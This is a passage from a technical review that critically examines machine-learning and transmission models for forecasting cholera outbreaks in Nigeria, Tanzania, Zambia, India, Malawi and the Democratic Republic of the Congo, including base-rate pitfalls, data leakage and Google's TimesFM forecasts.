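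Another method shuffles one input among the districts and measures how much worse the predictions become. If two inputs carry similar information, shuffling one worsens the predictions only slightly because the forest can still use the other, so both may look unimportant. Sikder and colleagues used a version that allows for such correlations. Open defecation was the most important input for predicting average incidence, but surface water was the most important for identifying high-incidence districts. Neither had a statistically significant link with cholera when tested alone. Because the ranking changed with the prediction task, even with the same districts and inputs, it would be a poor basis for deciding whether to build latrines or wells.

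An importance score doesn't show what would happen if someone changed the input. Open defecation is common in places that are also poor, remote and far from clinics, so it can serve as a proxy for all these conditions in the forest. Building toilets would change only the open defecation. Researchers would need to compare similar places with and without new toilets to find out how much cholera the toilets prevent.

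### Weekly warnings in 97 Nigerian areas

In *Topological data analysis for predicting disease outbreaks in humanitarian settings*, Opue, Okorie and Itita (2026) compared how well a random forest and other models predicted cholera surges up to four weeks ahead. Their data covered 97 of Nigeria's 774 local government areas from 2018 to 2023. The inputs covered weather, conflict, displacement, poverty, health services and the time since the last outbreak. A surge followed 7 per cent of the weekly observations. They tested each model on data from later years than the data used to train it.

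| Model | AUC | PR-AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.68 | 0.22 |
| Random forest | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.74 | 0.31 |
| Gradient boosting with added "shape" measures | 0.78 | 0.36 |

Gradient boosting also combines decision trees, but builds each one to correct the errors of the earlier trees. The added measures summarise the geometric shape of the data. One of them, a count of separate clusters, had the highest importance score of any input, although no ministry could change it.

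The best model had a negative predictive value of 98 per cent, but predicting no outbreak in every area every week would give 93 per cent. Its precision was 26 per cent. In areas without a recent outbreak, where a warning would be most useful, its AUC was only 0.68. The 97 areas had more conflict and displacement than the rest of the country, so the results may not apply elsewhere.

Some of the paper's figures are hard to reconcile. Opue and colleagues report 3.2 false alarms per area per year, but their table of outcomes lists 3,580, or about six per area per year. That table also includes every observation from 2018, a year they used only for training. The Brier scores for cholera range from 0.18 to 0.24, which does not fit the good calibration they report, since a constant forecast of 7 per cent would score 0.065. The ranking of the models may still be right, but the alarm rates need checking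 before anyone uses them for planning.

Researchers have also sorted places by risk in other ways. A 2025 WHO study, *Exploring the burden of cholera in the WHO African region*, groups countries or smaller areas with similar water and sanitation, then adds their cholera records. This avoids fitting the groups to past outbreaks, but the groups may not match differences in cholera risk. *Assessing the correlation between STAR health risk forecasts with actual health emergencies* (2026) compared official risk forecasts for West and Central Africa with the health emergencies that occurred over three years. The forecasts for Cameroon underestimated its 2022 cholera outbreak, which caused more than 1,700 cases.

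## Studies that report accuracy close to 100 per cent

When Opue and colleagues tested models on later years of Nigerian data, only 26 per cent of the best model's warnings were right. Other researchers have reported accuracy above 99 per cent. The highest figures are 99.62 per cent for a Nigerian model called CORP (Cholera Outbreak Risk Prediction) and 99.8 per cent for a decision tree for West Africa. Both appear in *Artificial Intelligence for Public Health Surveillance in Africa* (Tshimula, Kalengayi and colleagues, 2024), a review covering 11 diseases and health problems.

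The review cites Onyijen and colleagues (2023) for the decision tree and "Ahmad et al." for CORP. Library catalogues list Hauwa Ahmad Amshi as the first author of the CORP paper, *How can machine learning predict cholera* (Amshi, Prasad and colleagues, 2024). The review gives both models' accuracy but not the number of records, the share that were outbreaks or how the researchers split the data.

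### What 99.62 per cent could mean

An accuracy of 99.62 per cent means 38 errors in 10,000 predictions. How good that is depends on how often outbreaks occur (the base rate). The table shows the lowest sensitivity and precision that a model with this accuracy could have.

| Base rate | Accuracy of never warning | Lowest possible sensitivity | Lowest possible precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 99.8% | 0% | 0% |
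| 0.92% | 99.1% | 59% | 71% |
| 7% | 93% | 95% | 95% |
| 50% | 50% | 99% | 99% |

CORP would be far better than any of Opue and colleagues' models if outbreaks followed 7 per cent of the records, as they did in that study's data. If outbreaks followed 0.2 per cent of the records, CORP would be less accurate than a model that never predicts one.

A score this high could also occur if the same outbreak appears in both the training and test data, or if the inputs include data recorded during the outbreak, such as hospital admissions. The outbreak label may also have been calculated from the inputs. For example, if a month counts as an outbreak when a district has more than ten cases, and that month's case count is an input, a decision tree can learn the rule with a single split and be right every time without forecasting anything. The definition of the label is therefore the first thing to check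 in the West African study. The review gives no evidence that either model has any of these faults, but it also lacks the information needed to rule them out.

### The studies side by side

Leo, Luhanga and Michael (2019) used weather data in *Machine Learning Model for Imbalanced Cholera Dataset in Tanzania*. Moonga and Zimba (2025) built a system for Zambia, described in *A Context-Aware End-to-End Predictive Analytics Architecture for Cholera Early Warning*. Campbell and colleagues trained a random forest on satellite data for coastal India.

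| | CORP and the West African tree | Leo and colleagues | Moonga and Zimba | Campbell and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the model predicts | Outbreaks | A patient's laboratory result | An outbreak in a Zambian district | An outbreak in an Indian coastal district in a given month |
| Records | Not in the review | 2,951 patients | About 98 in the test | 8,581 district-months |
| Share positive | Not in the review | 7% | About 8% in the test | 0.9%, raised to 9% |
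| Covariates | Not in the review | Daily weather, district | Synthetic data on cases, weather, population and sanitation | Satellite data on sea and land, season, east or west coast |
| Treatment of rare outbreaks | Not in the review | Artificial positive records | Adjusted warning threshold | Artificial outbreaks, added before the split |
| Data split | Not in the review | 30 parts, each tested in turn | 80% training, 10% validation, 10% test | Random: 70% training, 30% test |
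| Baseline | Not in the review | Seven algorithms compared with each other | Logistic regression | Single decision tree, neural network |
| Measures | Accuracy | Sensitivity, specificity, balanced accuracy | Accuracy, precision, sensitivity, F1, AUC | Accuracy, sensitivity, F1, AUC |

The figures for Moonga and Zimba's test are calculated from their reported scores. None of the three teams reports a comparison with a simple estimate, such as last month's cases or the seasonal average.

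The table has no column for the 87 per cent accuracy for Nigeria that Moonga and Zimba credit to *Leveraging AI for early cholera detection and response* (Ibrahim, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025). That paper is a letter to a journal, and it contains no model, no data and no figure of 87 per cent.

### Laboratory results in Dar es Salaam

Leo and colleagues used records from 2015 to 2017 of patients in Dar es Salaam, all of whom had a laboratory result. Their models used the patient's district and the weather on the day of onset to predict whether the result was positive. This might help to identify which suspected cases are more likely to be cholera. But the models cannot predict whether an outbreak is about to start, because the data have no entries for days or places without patients.

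Without artificial records, Leo and colleagues' XGBoost model (a form of gradient boosting) identified 5.5 per cent of the positive patients and correctly classified 99.5 per cent of the others as negative. Its ordinary accuracy was therefore about 93 per cent, the same as it would have been if the model had called every patient negative. In its abstract, the team reported balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) rather than ordinary accuracy, and this was only 0.53.

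After the team added artificial positives and compressed the inputs, sensitivity rose to 80.5 per cent and specificity fell to 73 per cent. Balanced accuracy improved to 0.77, while ordinary accuracy fell to about 74 per cent. If 7 per cent of patients had cholera, about 18 per cent of those the model flagged would have had it.

Leo and colleagues describe adding the artificial records before dividing the data into 30 parts, which would have put artificial patients into the tests. But the tests probably contained only real patients, because the reported sensitivity varies by 0.17 from part to part. With only about seven real positives in each part, chance alone would make it vary by about 0.15. If artificial positives were included, each part would have about 90 positives and the variation would be about 0.04.

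Information could still have leaked through the dates. Patients who fell ill on the same day have the same weather data, and nearly all of them came from one district, Kinondoni. Unless the team kept each day's patients together, many test patients had exact matches in the training data. The team considered the data too poor to treat as a time series and did not test the models on later dates. The data also include a temperature of 0 °C, which is impossible in Dar es Salaam and is probably a missing value.

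Leo's follow-up thesis, *A reference machine learning model for prediction of cholera epidemics* (2020), combined three models with accuracies of 72 to 74 per cent into one that reached 78.5 per cent. The model did worse without the weather data, which is some evidence that the data helped. Leo also consulted 500 stakeholders, including nurses, doctors and patients, who agreed in 90 per cent of their responses that the model was robust. This measures their confidence in the model and is only weak evidence of its accuracy.

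### Eight outbreaks in synthetic Zambian data

Moonga and Zimba did not have ethical clearance to use patient data, so they created a synthetic dataset meant to resemble cholera in Zambia from 2017 to 2024. Their XGBoost model had an accuracy of 84.69 per cent, a precision of 34.78 per cent and a sensitivity of 100 per cent. These scores are consistent with a test on 98 records, including eight outbreaks, in which the model gave eight correct warnings and 15 false ones, or a larger test with the same proportions. In either case, a model that never warned of an outbreak would have had an accuracy of 91.8 per cent.

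Eight outbreaks are too few to establish that the model's sensitivity is "flawless", as Moonga and Zimba call it. A model that finds only three-quarters of outbreaks on average would find all eight about one time in ten. They also write that any outbreak predicted by their random forest is certain to be real, but its 100 per cent precision is based on a single warning, because its sensitivity was 12.5 per cent in a test with eight outbreaks.

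The synthetic data are a bigger problem than the small test. Whoever creates such data has to choose rules for how rain, sanitation and earlier cases lead to an outbreak, and a model can score well just by learning those rules. Moonga and Zimba do not explain how they generated the outbreaks or whether they split the data by date. Their scores show that the software works, but give almost no indication of how well it would predict cholera in a real district. Another Zambian system, by Simfukwe and Anbumozhi, has an F1 score of 86 per cent, but they used data from Yemen because they had no local digital records.

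Moonga and Zimba's system also recommends where to send supplies. It chooses the allocation that maximises

*Z* = Σ *R*ᵢ *c*ᵢⱼ *x*ᵢⱼ,

where *R*ᵢ is the predicted risk in region *i*, *c*ᵢⱼ is the effectiveness of resource *j* there, and *x*ᵢⱼ is the amount sent. The only limit they describe is the total stock of each resource. With no other limit, the best solution is to send the whole stock to one region. If two districts have risks of 0.81 and 0.80 and the supplies are equally effective in both, the district with 0.81 gets everything. A ministry would need to add a maximum for each district, based on how many patients it expects there.

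### Artificial outbreaks on the Indian coast

Campbell and colleagues' random forest has an accuracy of 0.99, a sensitivity of 0.895 and an AUC of 0.984. The original data had only 77 outbreaks in 8,581 district-months, so never warning would also have been 99 per cent accurate on the real records. (It is unclear why there were so many records, since 40 districts over nine years should give only 4,320.)

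Before splitting the data at random, the team used SMOTE to add artificial outbreaks, which raised the total from 77 to 850. At least 168 of the roughly 245 outbreaks in the test set were therefore artificial, because only 77 real ones existed. A random split would be expected to put only about 22 real outbreaks in the test set.

The forest found 221 of the 247 test outbreaks and raised one false alarm. It missed 26, which is close to the number of real outbreaks expected in the test, so it could have missed every real outbreak and still had a sensitivity of 89.5 per cent.

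The results for other oversampling ratios make this more plausible. With one outbreak for every ten quiet months, sensitivity was 89.5 per cent. When the team added artificial outbreaks until outbreaks were as common as quiet months, sensitivity rose to 99.2 per cent. The test would then have had about 2,550 outbreaks, of which the forest missed about 20. The number of misses hardly changed, even though the test had more than ten times as many artificial outbreaks. This would happen if the forest recognised nearly all the artificial outbreaks and very few of the real ones, though it isn't proof. The team could settle the question by reporting the results for the real outbreaks separately.

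The forest may have been able to identify artificial records by their fractions. Some inputs have only two possible values in real data, such as 0 for one coast and 1 for the other, but an artificial record can fall in between, at 0.4 for example. If the team did not round these values, a tree could pick out many of the artificial outbreaks with two splits. Three of the forest's four most important inputs had only two possible values in the real data, although importance scores often favour inputs with many possible values. One was the coast, and the other two recorded whether chlorophyll in the sea, a sign of plankton, had been higher or lower one and two months earlier.

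Campbell and colleagues also report results for individual districts. These do not show how the forest would perform in a new district, because the training data covered all 40. Every prediction was right in nine named districts with several test outbreaks. The forest missed the only test outbreak in Balasore and the only one in Navsari. Its accuracy in Balasore was still 96.2 per cent, because it was right about the 25 months without an outbreak. The team notes that districts with a single outbreak are hard to assess and recommends using several measures together.

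Even on real outbreaks, the model would give little or no advance warning. It uses sea salinity and land temperature from the month of the outbreak, and its inputs for earlier months are measured relative to that month. A health office would not have the complete figures until the month was over. The team also tried about 30 versions of the model and used the test data to choose between them, which tends to raise the score further. The team considered a separate validation set but decided there were too few outbreaks for one.

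Campbell and colleagues report these steps and give the counts needed to check them. They describe the model as exploratory and call for tests in other coastal areas.

### How the figures spread

Later papers repeat the scores with less and less of this detail. The review by Tshimula and colleagues lists Campbell and colleagues' accuracy of 0.99 just after Leo and colleagues' balanced accuracy of 0.767, as if the two were comparable. Leo and colleagues' model would have had an ordinary accuracy of about 0.93 if they had not corrected its failure to find most of the positive patients. The same part of the review includes an accuracy of 76 per cent for a model that classified emotions in social media posts about a South African outbreak.

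The review similarly lists a polio figure of 0.91 among the best performances of disease models. This figure was the estimated probability that polio would disappear from the Nigerian state of Kano by October 2015, not a measure of how often the model was right.

Tshimula and colleagues also write that cholera models "have informed public health strategies and resource allocation", citing the CORP paper, Leo and colleagues, and an article about UNICEF's work. But Leo and colleagues do not report that any ministry used their model. They recommend better data collection and plan to rerun the model with new weather data.

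The review *Cholera Outbreak in Nigeria* repeats the figures of 99 per cent accuracy and 89.5 per cent sensitivity from India. It suggests that similar satellite data could help predict outbreaks in coastal areas such as the Niger Delta. That may be worth testing, but Ibrahim and colleagues describe cholera as apparently endemic in northern Nigeria, far from the sea, so measurements of salinity and plankton in coastal water are unlikely to help much there.

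Ibrahim and colleagues cite a news item for an "89% success rate" in predicting cholera in coastal India. This figure is probably the sensitivity of 89.5 per cent that Campbell and colleagues reported. Sensitivity is the share of actual outbreaks that a model predicts, but a reader could easily take "success rate" to mean that 89 per cent of warnings were right.

The citation numbers in Moonga and Zimba's text do not match their reference list, so the 87 per cent accuracy they attribute to Ibrahim and colleagues may come from another study. They also credit a feasibility study in Lusaka Province with 88 per cent accuracy, but they list it as a research proposal in their references.

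### What a health budget would need

If a ministry applied a model with 99.62 per cent accuracy to each of Nigeria's 774 local government areas every month, it would make 9,288 predictions a year, and about 35 would be wrong. If outbreaks occurred in 0.92 per cent of those cases, there would be about 85 a year. The 35 errors could be missed outbreaks, false alarms or a mixture. The ministry would need to know how many of each to expect before it could budget for responses or judge how many outbreaks would take it by surprise.

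Moonga and Zimba's model gave 23 warnings for eight outbreaks. The Congolese release of emergency money described earlier provided 150,000 dollars per health zone. If the model's results held for real data and each warning led to spending of that amount, the responses would cost roughly 3.45 million dollars, or about 431,000 dollars for each outbreak found.

The budget also depends on how large the outbreaks would be and how much notice the ministry would get. None of the three models described in detail forecasts outbreak size. Leo and colleagues' model uses weather from the day of onset, and Campbell and colleagues' uses satellite data from the month of the outbreak. To give advance warning, both would need forecasts of those inputs, and errors in those forecasts would lower the models' scores.

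A ministry considering one of these models could ask its developers to produce the warnings the model would have given in each month of the past two years, using only the data available at the time. The ministry could then check those warnings against the outbreaks that followed, and do the same with a list of the districts that had the most cholera in the same month of earlier years. This would cost little and would show how many outbreaks the model predicted that the list missed.

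## Transmission models used to forecast cases

Transmission models use equations to describe how people catch cholera, recover and pass bacteria back into the water. Researchers adjust the parameters until the equations reproduce past case counts, then use them to forecast future cases. They can also use them to estimate what would happen if a ministry chlorinated a district's wells. A model that only finds patterns in past records can flag the district as at risk, but it can't show the effect of chlorination. However, very different parameter values can fit the same case counts, and there is little evidence yet that transmission models forecast cholera well in Africa.

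### People and bacteria

The basic model divides a population into susceptible people (*S*), infected people (*I*) and recovered people (*R*), who are immune for a time. It also tracks the concentration of cholera bacteria in the water (*B*). *Cholera transmission dynamic models for public health practitioners*, a review, starts from a model of this kind that Codeço published in 2001. One simple version is

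d*S*/d*t* = −*aSB*/(*H* + *B*) − *vS*

d*I*/d*t* = *aSB*/(*H* + *B*) − *gI*

d*R*/d*t* = *gI* + *vS*

d*B*/d*t* = *eI* − *mB*

Each line gives the change per day in one of the four quantities.

| Parameter | Meaning | What changes it |
|---|---|---|
| *a* | Highest daily rate at which susceptible people become infected | Safe drinking water lowers it, floods can raise it |
| *H* | Concentration of bacteria at which infection runs at half that rate | Usually fixed from earlier research |
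| *e* | Bacteria that each patient adds to the water per day | Toilets and sewers lower it, floods can raise it |
| *m* | Rate at which bacteria disappear from the water | Chlorine raises it, warmth can lower it |
| *g* | Recovery rate; 0.2 means an average illness of five days | Treatment |
| *v* | Rate at which vaccination makes people immune | Vaccine supply and effectiveness |

The number of people whom one patient infects at the start of an outbreak, *R*₀, follows from these parameters. A patient is ill for 1/*g* days and sheds *e* bacteria a day, which last 1/*m* days. While the concentration is low, each unit of bacteria infects *aS*₀/*H* people a day, where *S*₀ is the number of susceptible people at the start. Multiplying these gives

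*R*₀ = *aeS*₀ / (*gmH*).

The same transmission model can predict less cholera after light rain and more after a flood. *S1 – Model Description* describes such a model for Kolkata. Rain first adds water to ponds and canals, which dilutes the bacteria and lowers the infection rate. Once the water exceeds the area's storage capacity, the model switches to a flooded state, in which patients contaminate more water and people have more contact with it. Temperature also changes how fast the bacteria grow and how many the water can support.

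### Comparing responses by simulation

Suppose 100,000 people are susceptible and *R*₀ is 2. If the concentration of bacteria stays well below *H*, and no one is born or loses immunity before the outbreak ends, the share *z* of susceptible people who catch cholera satisfies *z* = 1 − exp(−*R*₀*z*). The table compares new toilets that keep 30 per cent of the bacteria out of the water with a vaccine that protects 60 per cent of recipients and reaches 40 per cent of people before the outbreak.

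| Response | Infections caused by the first patient | Total infections |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.00 | 79,700 |
| Toilets | 1.40 | 51,100 |
| Vaccination | 1.52 | 45,300 |
| Both | 1.06 | 9,000 |

Vaccination slows transmission less than the toilets do, but it prevents more infections because it also protects the recipients directly. Together they prevent 70,700 infections, more than the 63,000 expected from adding their separate effects. A random forest could make this comparison only if its training data included similar places with each combination of measures.

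Researchers have made such comparisons with more detailed models. *Optimizing one-dose and two-dose cholera vaccine allocation in outbreak settings* uses a separate model for each of several settings. The model for N'Djamena, Chad, distinguishes children under five from everyone else. *Impact of oral cholera vaccine outbreak response immunization in sub-Saharan Africa, 2010–2020* simulates single-dose campaigns in 1,192 past outbreaks, varying the campaigns' timing, coverage and starting criteria.

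Brhane, Ahmad and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical modeling of cholera dynamics with intrinsic growth considering constant interventions*, found that infections fell rapidly when they kept the vaccination rate fixed and varied treatment and sanitation. This doesn't show that sanitation is a better investment than vaccination, because a ministry would also need to know what each change in the rates costs and how long it takes. A sewer takes years to build, while a vaccination campaign can take days.

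### Eight countries, without vaccination

*Understanding cholera dynamics in African countries with persistent outbreaks* (Ebenezer, Iyaniwura and colleagues, 2025) fits a similar model to weekly WHO case counts from 2022 to 2024 and estimates *R*₀ for each country's outbreak. In this version, people become infected only once the bacteria exceed a minimum concentration.

| Country | *R*₀ |
|---|---|
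| Mozambique | 2.80 |
| Malawi | 2.39 |
| Sudan | 2.21 |
| Zambia | 2.13 |
| Comoros | 1.97 |
| Somalia | 1.78 |
| Cameroon | 1.42 |
| Zimbabwe | 1.41 |

The team judged the model by how closely it followed the counts used to fit it and by whether the calculation had settled on stable estimates. They did not hold back any later weeks to test forecasts.

The model has no terms for vaccination, sanitation, rainfall or temperature, so Ebenezer and colleagues draw no conclusion about how well vaccination would work. They recommend better sanitation and an end to open defecation, mainly because *R*₀ was sensitive to the rate at which patients shed bacteria into the water. Other research supports this advice, but the team did not simulate a sanitation programme.

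Their advice for particular countries has less support. They sorted the eight countries into three groups by type of problem: natural disasters, economic and infrastructure problems, and chronic sanitation problems. Most of the estimated parameters did not differ significantly between the groups. They advise Malawi and Mozambique, the disaster group, to reduce their high shedding rates, but Malawi's estimated rate was the lowest of the eight. They also say the economic group has poor recovery rates, although it includes Zimbabwe, which had the fastest estimated recovery.

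Some of the parameters also look unrealistic. The model fixes the death rate among patients at 0.105 a week and estimates Malawi's recovery rate at 0.41 a week, which together imply that 20 per cent of patients die. Malawi reported about 1,770 deaths among 59,000 cases, or 3 per cent. The model's estimate of 56,280 susceptible people in Malawi is lower than the number of reported cases. The estimate probably reflects how many cases clinics recorded during the fitted period, and would be a poor guide to how many people need a vaccine.

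### Forecasting Malawi after the peak

Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Developing cholera outbreak forecasting through qualitative dynamics*, tested their forecasts on data from after the period used to fit their models. They took 72 weekly national figures from Malawi's health ministry, fitted the models to the first 60 (28 February 2022 to 17 April 2023) and forecast the last 12 (up to 10 July 2023).

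One team combined a transmission model with two standard forecasting methods. ARIMA predicts each value from a weighted sum of earlier values and forecast errors, while an autoregressive neural network can learn curved relationships between past and future values. In the combined versions, each method also receives the number of infections estimated by the transmission model. The team refitted the transmission model using only the first 60 weeks, so that its estimates would not include information from the test data.

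| Method | Mean absolute error | RMSE |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network with transmission model | 235 | 237 |
| Neural network alone | 724 | 779 |
| SETAR (switches between two or more simple equations) | 1,224 | 1,319 |
| ARIMA with transmission model | 2,708 | 2,807 |
| Exponential smoothing | 2,918 | 3,250 |
| ARIMA alone | 6,912 | 7,832 |
| Last value plus average past growth | 6,912 | 7,832 |

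Adding the transmission model improved both ARIMA and the neural network. Ghosh and colleagues write that both combinations beat the methods that use only case data, but SETAR and the neural network alone had smaller errors than ARIMA combined with the transmission model.

The figures labelled as weekly cases are almost certainly running totals. They average 44,425 over the first 60 weeks, which would mean about 2.7 million cases, but Malawi reported only about 59,000 for the whole outbreak. The errors are also consistent with running totals. A running total that rose from 2,007 to 65,833 grew by about 1,080 a week, and a forecast that continued that growth after the outbreak ended would have an average error of about 6,900.

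The total number of cases had almost stopped rising by the test period. The reported errors imply that it averaged about 65,920 and grew by roughly 11 a week. A forecast that simply repeated the last training value, 65,833, would therefore have been wrong by only about 85 on average. The team did not include this baseline. The best model had an average error of 235, which gives it a skill of about −1.8 relative to the baseline. That error is also larger than the number of new cases in all 12 weeks.

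In the test, the neural network with the transmission model identified the end of an epidemic better than methods that continued the earlier trend. The test gives no evidence that the model could forecast the start of an outbreak or the height of its peak. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that the limited number of cases may keep the model from representing cholera accurately, and that their models might predict sudden peaks poorly. A fairer test would convert the totals to new cases per week and make forecasts from several dates while the outbreak was still growing.

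Running totals may also have distorted the transmission model. With its starting value of 5,646 patients, the model's recovery formula gives an average illness of about 66 days, compared with five days in the Kolkata model. If the team fitted the number of infected people to a running total, which never falls, patients in the model would have to recover very slowly to match it.

The model also combines vaccination and disinfection in one parameter, so it cannot compare them. The parameter removes bacteria from the water, as disinfection does, but vaccination protects people. Ghosh and colleagues report that transmission may become unpredictable as this parameter rises, a finding that could wrongly discourage disinfection. The erratic pattern, which they plotted for values between 4.4 and 6, may come from the calculation itself. They used a time step of 0.45, and with a step that long, the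 simplest method of solving the equations becomes unstable when the parameter passes about 4.6.

### MOSAIC

The Institute for Disease Modeling (2024) is building a much larger simulation for sub-Saharan Africa, the Metapopulation Outbreak Simulation with Agent-based Implementation for Cholera (MOSAIC). According to the project page *Rationale*, MOSAIC aims to make weekly predictions that help decide when and where to use scarce vaccine. Its recent case data are national weekly counts, so it is best suited to country-level forecasts. These could help an agency divide a stockpile between countries, but would not help a ministry choose between health zones.

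Within each place, the software tracks bacteria in the water and the number of people who are susceptible, exposed, infected with or without symptoms, recovered, or vaccinated with one or two doses. The published code stores group totals for each place and does not follow individuals, despite "agent-based" in the name. The forecasts are meant to be weekly, but the software seems to calculate in days, since it uses daily seasonal patterns and measures the survival of bacteria in days.

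According to the project's *Data* page, the developers have collected:

- yearly cases and deaths from 1970 to August 2024, and weekly counts from January 2023 to August 2024
- records of vaccination campaigns
- air passenger bookings, and mobile phone records from Namibia
- past weather, storms and floods
- access to water and sanitation, and population, birth and death rates

Climate acts partly through the survival of bacteria. The software gives each place and time a suitability score, ψ, between 0 and 1 and calculates the rate at which bacteria disappear as

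δ = 1 / [*d*_short + *f*(ψ)(*d*_long − *d*_short)],

where *d*_short and *d*_long are survival times in the worst and best conditions, and *f* is a curve from 0 to 1. If those times were 3 and 90 days and *f*(ψ) were 0.5, bacteria would last 46.5 days on average.

Travel links the places. In simplified form, the number of infected people present in place *j* is

(1 − τ*ⱼ*)*Iⱼ* + Σ π*ᵢⱼ*τ*ᵢIᵢ*,

where τ is the probability that a person travels and π*ᵢⱼ* is the share of travellers from *i* who go to *j*. If 10,000 people are infected in one country, one in 1,000 travels on a given day and a fifth of those go to a particular neighbour, that neighbour receives two infected visitors. The estimate depends on good travel data, and air bookings miss people who cross a border on foot or by bus.

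According to the *Scenarios* page, the developers plan to compare different times and places for vaccination, including delays in emergency campaigns, as well as improvements in WASH and the effects of future cyclones and floods.

MOSAIC was still under development when the institute compiled its site in September 2024. The developers released the first alpha version of the simulation software, for early testing, in April 2025. According to the *Changelog*, in July 2025 they corrected how climate suitability affected bacteria, and in January 2026 they added a new method for estimating deaths. They have since released version 0.15.0, *LASIK*.

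MOSAIC's developers do not appear to have published a test of its forecasts. According to the documentation in *laser.cholera package*, the software can score how well a simulation matches reported cases and deaths and, optionally, the timing and height of peaks. Those scores would measure forecasting ability only if the simulation were compared with data from after the period used to fit the model.

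### What case counts cannot determine

A model that fits the case data well can still give false confidence in its parameters. In their model of cholera in Malawi, Ghosh and colleagues multiply the infection rates by (1 − ω), where ω is the effectiveness of water sanitation, and estimate that ω is 0.87 (95 per cent interval 0.83 to 0.89). But ω appears in the equations only in this product, so lowering it to 0.74 and halving both infection rates would produce exactly the same cases. The data therefore cannot distinguish good sanitation and highly infectious cholera from worse sanitation and less infectious cholera. The narrow interval must come from other choices in the fitting, such as starting values or limits on the parameters.

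Infections without symptoms cause a similar problem. A district that records 10,000 cases has had 40,000 infections if one in four is recorded, but a million if only one in 100 is. In the second case, many more people may now be immune. Both scenarios can fit the case counts so far but lead to very different forecasts for the following year. Blood surveys, water samples and household studies could help narrow the range of estimates.

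Researchers can address some of this uncertainty by running the model with many plausible sets of parameters and checking whether the same response remains best. In the earlier example, the best response depends on *R*₀. With Mozambique's estimated *R*₀ of 2.80, vaccination alone would leave about 63,000 infections and toilets alone about 78,500. With Zimbabwe's 1.41, vaccination would leave about 9,900 infections, while toilets would reduce the number of people each patient infects to just below 1 and prevent a large outbreak.

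## Google's forecasts for the Democratic Republic of the Congo

Google and WHO's regional office for Africa have tested two kinds of cholera forecast on Congolese surveillance records. The first, in a test published in October 2025, predicted the number of cases in the coming weeks. The second, in a test published in October 2026, listed the health zones where an outbreak was most likely to emerge. Both rely on patterns in past counts and on data that Google collects about places, such as what people there search for online. Unlike transmission models, they have no equations for how cholera spreads.

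Google has said that combining its methods produced a gain of "over 35%", but its forecasting model had already achieved that gain using case counts alone. In the later and better documented test, which used a weekly list of five health zones, the data about places added about one correct zone every three weeks.

### A forecasting model trained mostly on web traffic

TimesFM is a neural network that Google trained on a huge collection of time series so that it could forecast series it had never seen. A user enters past case counts and gets a forecast without first fitting a model to them, which is called zero-shot forecasting.

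*A decoder-only foundation model for time-series forecasting* (Das, Kong and colleagues, 2023) describes the original version. The network splits the past values into blocks of 32 and converts each block into a list of numbers. It processes the blocks much as a language model processes words, with each block drawing on the ones before it, and then outputs the next 128 values at once. Three years of weekly cholera counts would fill about five blocks, and a 20-week forecast would need only one output. To forecast more than 128 values, the network adds its output to the history and repeats the process.

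Most of the real training data consisted of Wikipedia page-view counts, about 300 billion values in all. Das and colleagues added the popularity of some 22,000 Google searches, records such as road traffic and electricity use, and three million artificial series with trends, seasons and sudden jumps. Little of this relates to disease, but interest in a news event can rise quickly, peak and fade much as an epidemic does, so some of the patterns may carry over to epidemics.

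TimesFM probably forecasts poorly when a series has long runs of zeros. Das and colleagues removed page-view series with too many zeros from the training data, and left out less popular searches because more than half of their values were zero. Case counts in most Congolese health zones resemble the excluded series more than the ones they kept. In *Foundation or Formula*, Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory (2026) tested a newer version, TimesFM-3, which was introduced that August (Jain and Sen, 2026, *TimesFM-3*). They used 7,200 artificial series and found that it had no advantage over simple benchmarks on those made up mostly of zeros. TimesFM is therefore probably better suited to national or provincial totals than to single health zones.

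On the other artificial series, TimesFM-3 avoided large failures. Over 12 steps, its error was never more than 1.31 times that of the best method for that type and length of series, while every classical method had at least one case where its error was at least 2.2 times the best. The classical methods failed most badly when the data covered only two seasonal cycles. The Congolese records go back to 2010, so a classical method would have many more cycles to learn from. Results on real epidemics favour TimesFM more clearly. In *EpiCastBench*, TimesFM and another pretrained model, Chronos-2, won more head-to-head comparisons than any classical or other deep learning method.

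### Describing a place in 200 numbers

The Population Dynamics embeddings describe each place with a list of numbers that a model can use as covariates. Google builds them from three kinds of data:

- how often people in a place search for particular topics, such as a symptom
- how many businesses and facilities it has in 1,192 categories, such as pharmacies, and how busy they are
- its weather and air pollution

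In the standard version, a neural network compresses these measures into an embedding of 330 numbers, then rebuilds the original measures from it. Training adjusts the network to make the rebuilt measures as close as possible to the originals, which forces the embedding to keep the main differences between places. This training uses no disease records. *General Geospatial Inference with a Population Dynamics Foundation Model* (2024) introduced the method and combined the embeddings with TimesFM to forecast unemployment and poverty.

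For the 2026 cholera test, Muslim and colleagues compressed the data with principal component analysis, a much older statistical method, instead of this neural network. The Democratic Republic of the Congo had too few regions and too little online activity to train the network. Principal component analysis replaces measures that tend to rise and fall together with a smaller set of combined ones. If health zones with many pharmacies also have many banks and busy markets, for example, one number can represent all three. This produced 200 numbers per health zone. The cholera results are therefore evidence about Google's data on Congolese places more than about its neural network.

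The individual numbers in the embeddings have no clear meaning. If the embeddings move a health zone up the list, officials cannot tell whether its markets, weather or residents' searches were responsible, so they get no hint about what to fix.

### Where the 35 per cent came from

*Earth AI* (Bell, Aides and colleagues, 2025) used TimesFM 2.0 to forecast weekly cholera cases from the records of 24 Congolese provinces. It reports three improvements, all in one paragraph.

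| Inputs to TimesFM | Compared with | Level | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case counts only | Prophet | National, 20 weeks | 35.4% lower RMSE |
| Case counts and weather | Not stated | Not stated | 32.7%, measure not stated |
| Case counts and embeddings | TimesFM with case counts only | Regional | 5% lower RMSE |

The 35.4 per cent figure is the clearest, but Prophet is a weak baseline for an epidemic. It is an older forecasting tool that fits a trend and a seasonal pattern to each series. Das and colleagues class it as non-autoregressive, meaning it does not calculate the next values from the latest ones. If cases have tripled in a month, Prophet tends to forecast a return to its usual curve, while TimesFM can continue the rise. Bell and colleagues also report that TimesFM beat SARIMAX, a seasonal version of ARIMA that can use covariates, but they do not give the margin. They report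 no comparison with simple forecasts that repeat the latest count or use the seasonal average.

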